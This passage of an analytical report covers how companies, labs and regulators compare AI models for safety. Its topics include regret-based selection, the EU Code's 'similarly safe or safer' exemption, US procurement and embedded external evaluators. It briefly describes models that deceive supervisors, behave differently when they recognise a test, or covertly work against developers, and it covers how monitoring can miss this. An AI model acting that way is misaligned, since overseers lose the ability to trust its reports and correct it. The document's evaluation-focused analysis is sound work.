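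The choice under minimax regret can also depend on a model that the company would never use. Suppose agent tasks are expected to make up 10% to 35% of requests. Over that range, A's largest regret (its harm rate minus the best model's) is 2.25 points and B's is 1.5, so the rule selects B. Now add a candidate C that does no harm on ordinary requests but has a harm rate of 28% on agent tasks. C is the best model when agent tasks are 10% of requests, which raises B's largest regret to 2.5 points. C's largest regret is 3.75 points, so the rule now selects A. A company should therefore remove unacceptable candidates before it applies the rule.

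*A shortlist followed by a test* replaces assumptions about the mix with evidence. Choosing well takes less data than proving which model is better. If agent tasks make up 40% of requests, B is 3 points safer. Detecting that gap with 80% probability takes about 870 requests at the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, but a test of only 100 requests would put B ahead about 83% of the time. Choosing the model that does better in that smaller test would lose 0.5 points of safety on average, compared with 3.0 for following the static ranking.

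Choosing carefully which test items to label can reduce the work further. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) introduced CODA, a method for choosing among models that sort items into fixed classes. CODA first estimates each candidate's accuracy by treating the candidates' combined prediction for each item as a provisional answer. A person then labels the item expected to best distinguish the leading candidates, CODA updates its estimates, and the process repeats. Over 26 selection tasks, CODA found a model within 1% of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time.

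CODA did much worse than random labeling on two tasks in which one class was far more common than the other. In one, it chose a model that gave the same answer to every item. Harmful responses are also rare in many safety tests, so a company would have to check that a similar method does not favor a model just for doing well on the common cases. Open-ended answers would require a different version of the method.

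A shortlist also fails if it excludes the best model. A confidence set of possible winners accounts for noise in the static test, but not for a change in the mix of requests. If the static test were large enough, the set would contain only model A. When the future mix is uncertain, a shortlist should therefore include the overall leader and the leader on each important type of request.

*An absolute limit* can rule out every candidate, which a ranking cannot do. With a limit of 5%, A is acceptable only while agent tasks make up less than about 17% of requests, and B is never acceptable within the expected range. With a limit of 6.5%, B passes at every expected share, while A fails above 25%. If several models pass, the company can choose among them by usefulness or price. However, a limit relies on the harm rate itself, which often changes more between test and use than the order of the models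 does, and a lenient judge can let every model pass.

The company could also use both models. If it sends ordinary requests to A and agent tasks to B, the harm rate is 2.6% with 10% agent tasks and 4.4% with 40%, lower than either model achieves alone and below the 5% limit. To do this, it has to recognize each request's type before a model answers. Bhatti and Vaddina tested programs that learned to assign requests to models. The programs did better on average than the best single model chosen in hindsight when the categories were familiar, but almost always sent everything to one model when the categories were new. Adding up the winners' scores understates the total harm of such a system, because the optimizer's curse affects the choice of model for every type of request.

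### When the leaderboard is enough

If one model leads by a wide margin on every category that matters, most of these rules favor it. The exception is an absolute limit, which the leader could still fail to meet. Whatever the mix of categories, the leader has the lowest expected harm and the lowest worst-case harm, so nothing is lost by choosing it over another model. Noise is also a minor concern with a wide margin. In Smith and Winkler's example, when the options were three standard errors apart, picking the top-ranked one was right 98% of the time, and its estimated value was barely overstated.

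Bhatti and Vaddina found that choosing among 20 models by average accuracy on LLMRouterBench, a collection of ability tests, lost no accuracy, because the same model had the best average on new questions and on new datasets. That result applies to a user with a broad mix of tasks. For a single new dataset, choosing by results on the other datasets lost 3.1 points, and choosing by other questions from the same dataset lost 2.2.

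More testing can reduce harm only if it changes the choice. Suppose that, after reading the results by category, a company thinks there is a 5% chance that another candidate is safer in use, and expects that candidate's rate of harmful responses to be 1 percentage point lower if it is. Even a perfect test would prevent an average of only one harmful response per 2,000 requests. A company with a small internal tool could reasonably skip it. For a product that handles 10 million requests a month, the same test would prevent about 5,000 harmful responses a month on average, so it could be worth running even when one model clearly leads.

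## How labs and regulators use comparisons between models

Labs and governments compare models too, often for purposes other than finding the best one. What a wrong comparison costs depends on the purpose.

| Use | Models compared | Result of a wrong comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A lab chooses which version to release | Versions of one model | It releases a less safe version than it could have |
| A lab argues that a new model adds no risk | The new model and an earlier or rival one | It treats a riskier model as a familiar one |
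| A public agency chooses a supplier | Competing products | It buys the less safe product |
| A regulator lightens a company's duties | A new model and a reference model | A riskier model gets less scrutiny |

Neither the EU's Code of Practice for advanced models nor the US government's December 2025 procurement memorandum requires anyone to choose the top-ranked model. To qualify for lighter duties under the EU Code, a lab only has to show that its new model is no worse than another. Showing this can take more data than picking the better of two models, because a test too small to detect a difference makes the two look equal.

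### Comparisons in release decisions

A lab that compares versions of its own model can run them all on the same items with the same software. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during training) of its o3 model, as well as the final candidates for launch. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints on strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. If a lab uses such results to pick a checkpoint, the winner's curse applies, so it should retest the winner on new items before publishing a harm rate.

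OpenAI says outside tests supplement the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A good result relative to an earlier model therefore doesn't replace the company's own assessment.

Anthropic has used comparisons between models to extend a safety argument to other models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. The argument covers Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". Extending it to less capable models is reasonable if the danger requires a high level of ability. The extension would be weaker for a risk that depends on a model's tendencies, since a less capable model can be more willing to deceive its users.

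Similarity to earlier models is only part of Anthropic's case. When METR reviewed a 2025 pilot report, it listed this similarity as one of seven kinds of evidence. The others included tests of ability, an alignment audit, the behavior of deployed models and information about safeguards.

Some comparisons with earlier models rest on very little data. The web page *METR*, which summarizes the nonprofit's work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Even if Mythos had found all five and Opus none, the difference would not have been significant under the exact McNemar test described earlier. Independently of this comparison, METR found that Mythos judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

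Labs have also tested each other's models. VentureBeat reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic did this, reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well. Anthropic cautioned that its tests put models in difficult simulated situations rather than ordinary use. These tests can reveal weaknesses that a lab's own staff missed, but a buyer choosing between the labs' products for everyday work would need other evidence.

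### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" provision

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the current threshold at more than 10²⁵ calculations during training. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how companies can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that companies can use it to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter.

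Every company that follows this chapter has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it may compare a new model with a "safe reference model" that meets three conditions:

1. The reference model was on the market before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
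2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the company's own models and for others if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

An older model can therefore serve as a reference even if it hasn't gone through the Code's assessment. The second condition makes it hard to use a rival's closed model, so companies will probably compare their new models mostly with their own earlier ones.

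The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it also meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
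3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

Lower scores count as safer, as in Microsoft's test of dangerous knowledge, so a testing error can make a model look safe. If the grading program can't read a new model's correct answers, the model's score falls and it may qualify as safe.

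### Duties that the comparison relaxes

Qualifying removes some of a company's duties, mainly those that let outsiders examine the model.

| Duty | When it no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model for a risk | The model qualifies for that risk |
| Give external evaluators free access after release, including to available reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | The model qualifies for that risk |
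| Update the report to the AI Office at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | The model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model's risk report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where needed to assess or reduce risk | All the company's models are similarly safe or safer |

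A favorable comparison reduces outside scrutiny but doesn't, by itself, permit a release. The company still has to assess the model, decide that its risks are acceptable, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. It also has to monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. During that time, a model with no valid reference can stay in use without an external evaluation.

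The Code uses a simpler comparison for security. A company need not follow its rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. But the exemption doesn't specify a benchmark or margin, and a model that is weaker overall than a downloadable one can still be better at a particular dangerous task.

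In September 2026, the European Commission's page on the Code still showed the July 2025 version and mentioned no amendment. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code, and further guidance could come through that group. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* says the taskforce can contribute to guidance documents and that enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. On July 17, the taskforce's members discussed how to implement specific measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

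### Which premises the provision protects

The comparison depends on the same six premises as choosing a model from a leaderboard. The Code includes some safeguard for each premise, but leaves gaps.

| Premise | Protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More than noise | A safety margin for measurement error | The Code sets no size for the margin |
| 2. Domain of use | No materially different way for the harm to occur | The company may fail to foresee one |
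| 3. Format and scoring | State-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities | The company chooses the benchmarks and settings |
| 4. Time | Report updates when the model, its use or the evidence changes materially | No routine six-month update |
| 5. Kind of safety | A separate comparison for each risk | Low ability doesn't imply good behavior |
| 6. Deployed system | Tests with the tools and scaffolds expected in use | Customers may build something different |

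Requiring the new model to score no higher on any benchmark is stricter than requiring its average score to be no higher. If it meets the stricter requirement, no reweighting of the benchmarks can put it ahead in dangerous ability, just as no change in the mix of requests can reverse the ranking when one model leads on every type of request.

A requirement that a new model score no higher than an older one on any benchmark is hard to meet exactly. If the two models are equally capable and are tested on five independent benchmarks, the new one has only about a 3% chance of meeting it. Companies therefore need to allow for some error, and the size of that allowance can determine whether a model passes.

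Suppose the new model is 5 points better than its reference at a dangerous task. Both answer the same 200 questions and get about half of them right. If the correlation between their results is 0.3, the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points. A company that treats the scores as equal unless the 95% interval excludes zero would miss the increase about 78% of the time. With 2,000 questions, it would miss the increase only about 3% of the time, so this reading of the rule gives companies an incentive to use small tests.

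A better reading requires the company to show that any increase is small. It could set 3 points as the largest harmless increase and require the upper end of the interval to be below that. If the two models had the same measured score, the upper end would be 8.2 points with 200 questions and 2.6 with 2,000, so the model would qualify only with the larger test. Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which fits this reading better, but they don't prescribe a calculation.

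Premise 5 has the most serious gap. A new model could score lower than its reference on hacking tests and still be more inclined to deceive the people supervising it. The third condition covers such tendencies, but mainly those the company knows about. External evaluators might discover the others, but under the exemption the company doesn't have to involve them. A company that wants to rely on the comparison should therefore test tendencies as well as abilities.

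Small increases could also build up over several releases. The Code doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped external evaluation has completed the "full" assessment and can become a reference itself. If it can, and five successive models each score 2 points above the one before, the fifth would score 10 points above the original reference. Comparing every release with the last externally evaluated model would prevent this.

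### How US agencies compare models

US federal agencies require each language model they buy to meet certain rules. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (White House Office of Management and Budget, 2025), issued on December 11, calls for "reliable outputs free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff in a letter that agencies must enforce two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, when they buy language models.

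According to CDO Magazine's *OMB Issues New Guidance to Enforce “Unbiased” AI Across Federal Agencies* (2025), suppliers must provide enough information to show that their models follow these principles, but agencies should not ask for sensitive technical data such as model weights. A high place on a safety leaderboard would be weak evidence that a model follows them, because a model can refuse every request for weapons advice and still give inaccurate or politically slanted answers. If several models met both principles, an agency would need other reasons to choose among them.

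Other parts of the government are developing ways to make that choice. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies, partnered with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* (2026) describes the aim as consistent methods for testing AI systems before agencies use them in real work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will support USAi, a GSA platform for testing and buying AI.

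Under the agreement, CAISI will help GSA select and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI will also support guidelines for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterward.

Agencies can also try models on USAi before they buy, according to GSA. Bordoloi (2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies were using the platform and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. A shared platform lets an agency run its own requests on several models without building the software for each one.

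### Evaluators inside the labs

A comparison made just before release can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons to examine more than the final version:

- A model can cause severe harm while the company is using it internally, before the public has access.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment.
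- Models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

Apollo has since become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, no benchmark score can show whether a company's monitoring has gaps.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given METR staff access similar to that of employees. Six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR can tell the public whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

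METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But readers can't check much of the reasoning, and even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

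Using this access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A ranking could not have provided this finding, because a model's rank among other models doesn't show whether it has reached a fixed level of ability.

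On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower program involving four organizations. The details come from OpenAI's description, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from two of the assessors, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

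| Assessor | Subject | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly findings for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
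| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with access to a handful of models |

The agreements limit what the assessors can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

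Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and it acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment for the work.

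Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

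These assessments can't yet show which lab is safer. METR works with both companies, but its first high-access assessment at Anthropic was about how much AI is speeding up AI research, while in its first embedded assessment at OpenAI it will look for misbehavior in one training run. If METR reported more problems at one company, the difference could come from the question it studied or the access it had rather than from the models. To compare the labs, METR would need to ask the same questions at both, with similar access and similar rights to publish.

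### One common test or many configurations

Common tests cost less than separate assessments because evaluators can design a test once and run it on every model. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. At that rate, one team evaluating five configurations of a product one after another would need at least 100 business days. A small company might not be able to afford that, and a model could change before the team finished.

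Other researchers can also rerun a common public test and look for errors, while readers of METR's assessment at Anthropic have to trust its account of the redacted evidence. In an interview cited by EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, stressed that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Fixing the prompts, scaffold and scoring prevents labs from searching for the combination that makes their models look safest. But it also gives developers a known target to train for, so regulators would have to keep adding new test items.

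The case for testing each configuration is that the common settings may not match anyone's product. The map-reduce scaffold alone reversed the ranking of DeepSeek and Llama. A regulator that tests only the model, without its tools and filters, could approve a dangerous combination of model and tools, or impose extra requirements on a company whose filters already prevent the harm.

A common test may be most useful for deciding which models need closer examination. Suppose regulators compare 100 new models with their reference models, and ten are materially riskier. The common test correctly flags eight of those ten and wrongly flags nine of the other 90. External evaluators then examine 17 models instead of 100, but two riskier models are among the 83 they don't examine. Missing two could be acceptable if the potential harm is minor, but could be too many if the risk is that the models help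 with biological weapons.

A longer version of the same test would catch the two missed models only if noise had hidden their risk. If they behave dangerously only with certain tools, the evaluators have to test them with those tools. Random audits of the exempt models would help measure how often the test misses a risky model, but an audit of eight of the 83 would have about an 82% chance of including neither of the two. The evaluators could instead start with the exempt models that have the most users or the widest access to tools, since an undetected failure there would do the most harm.
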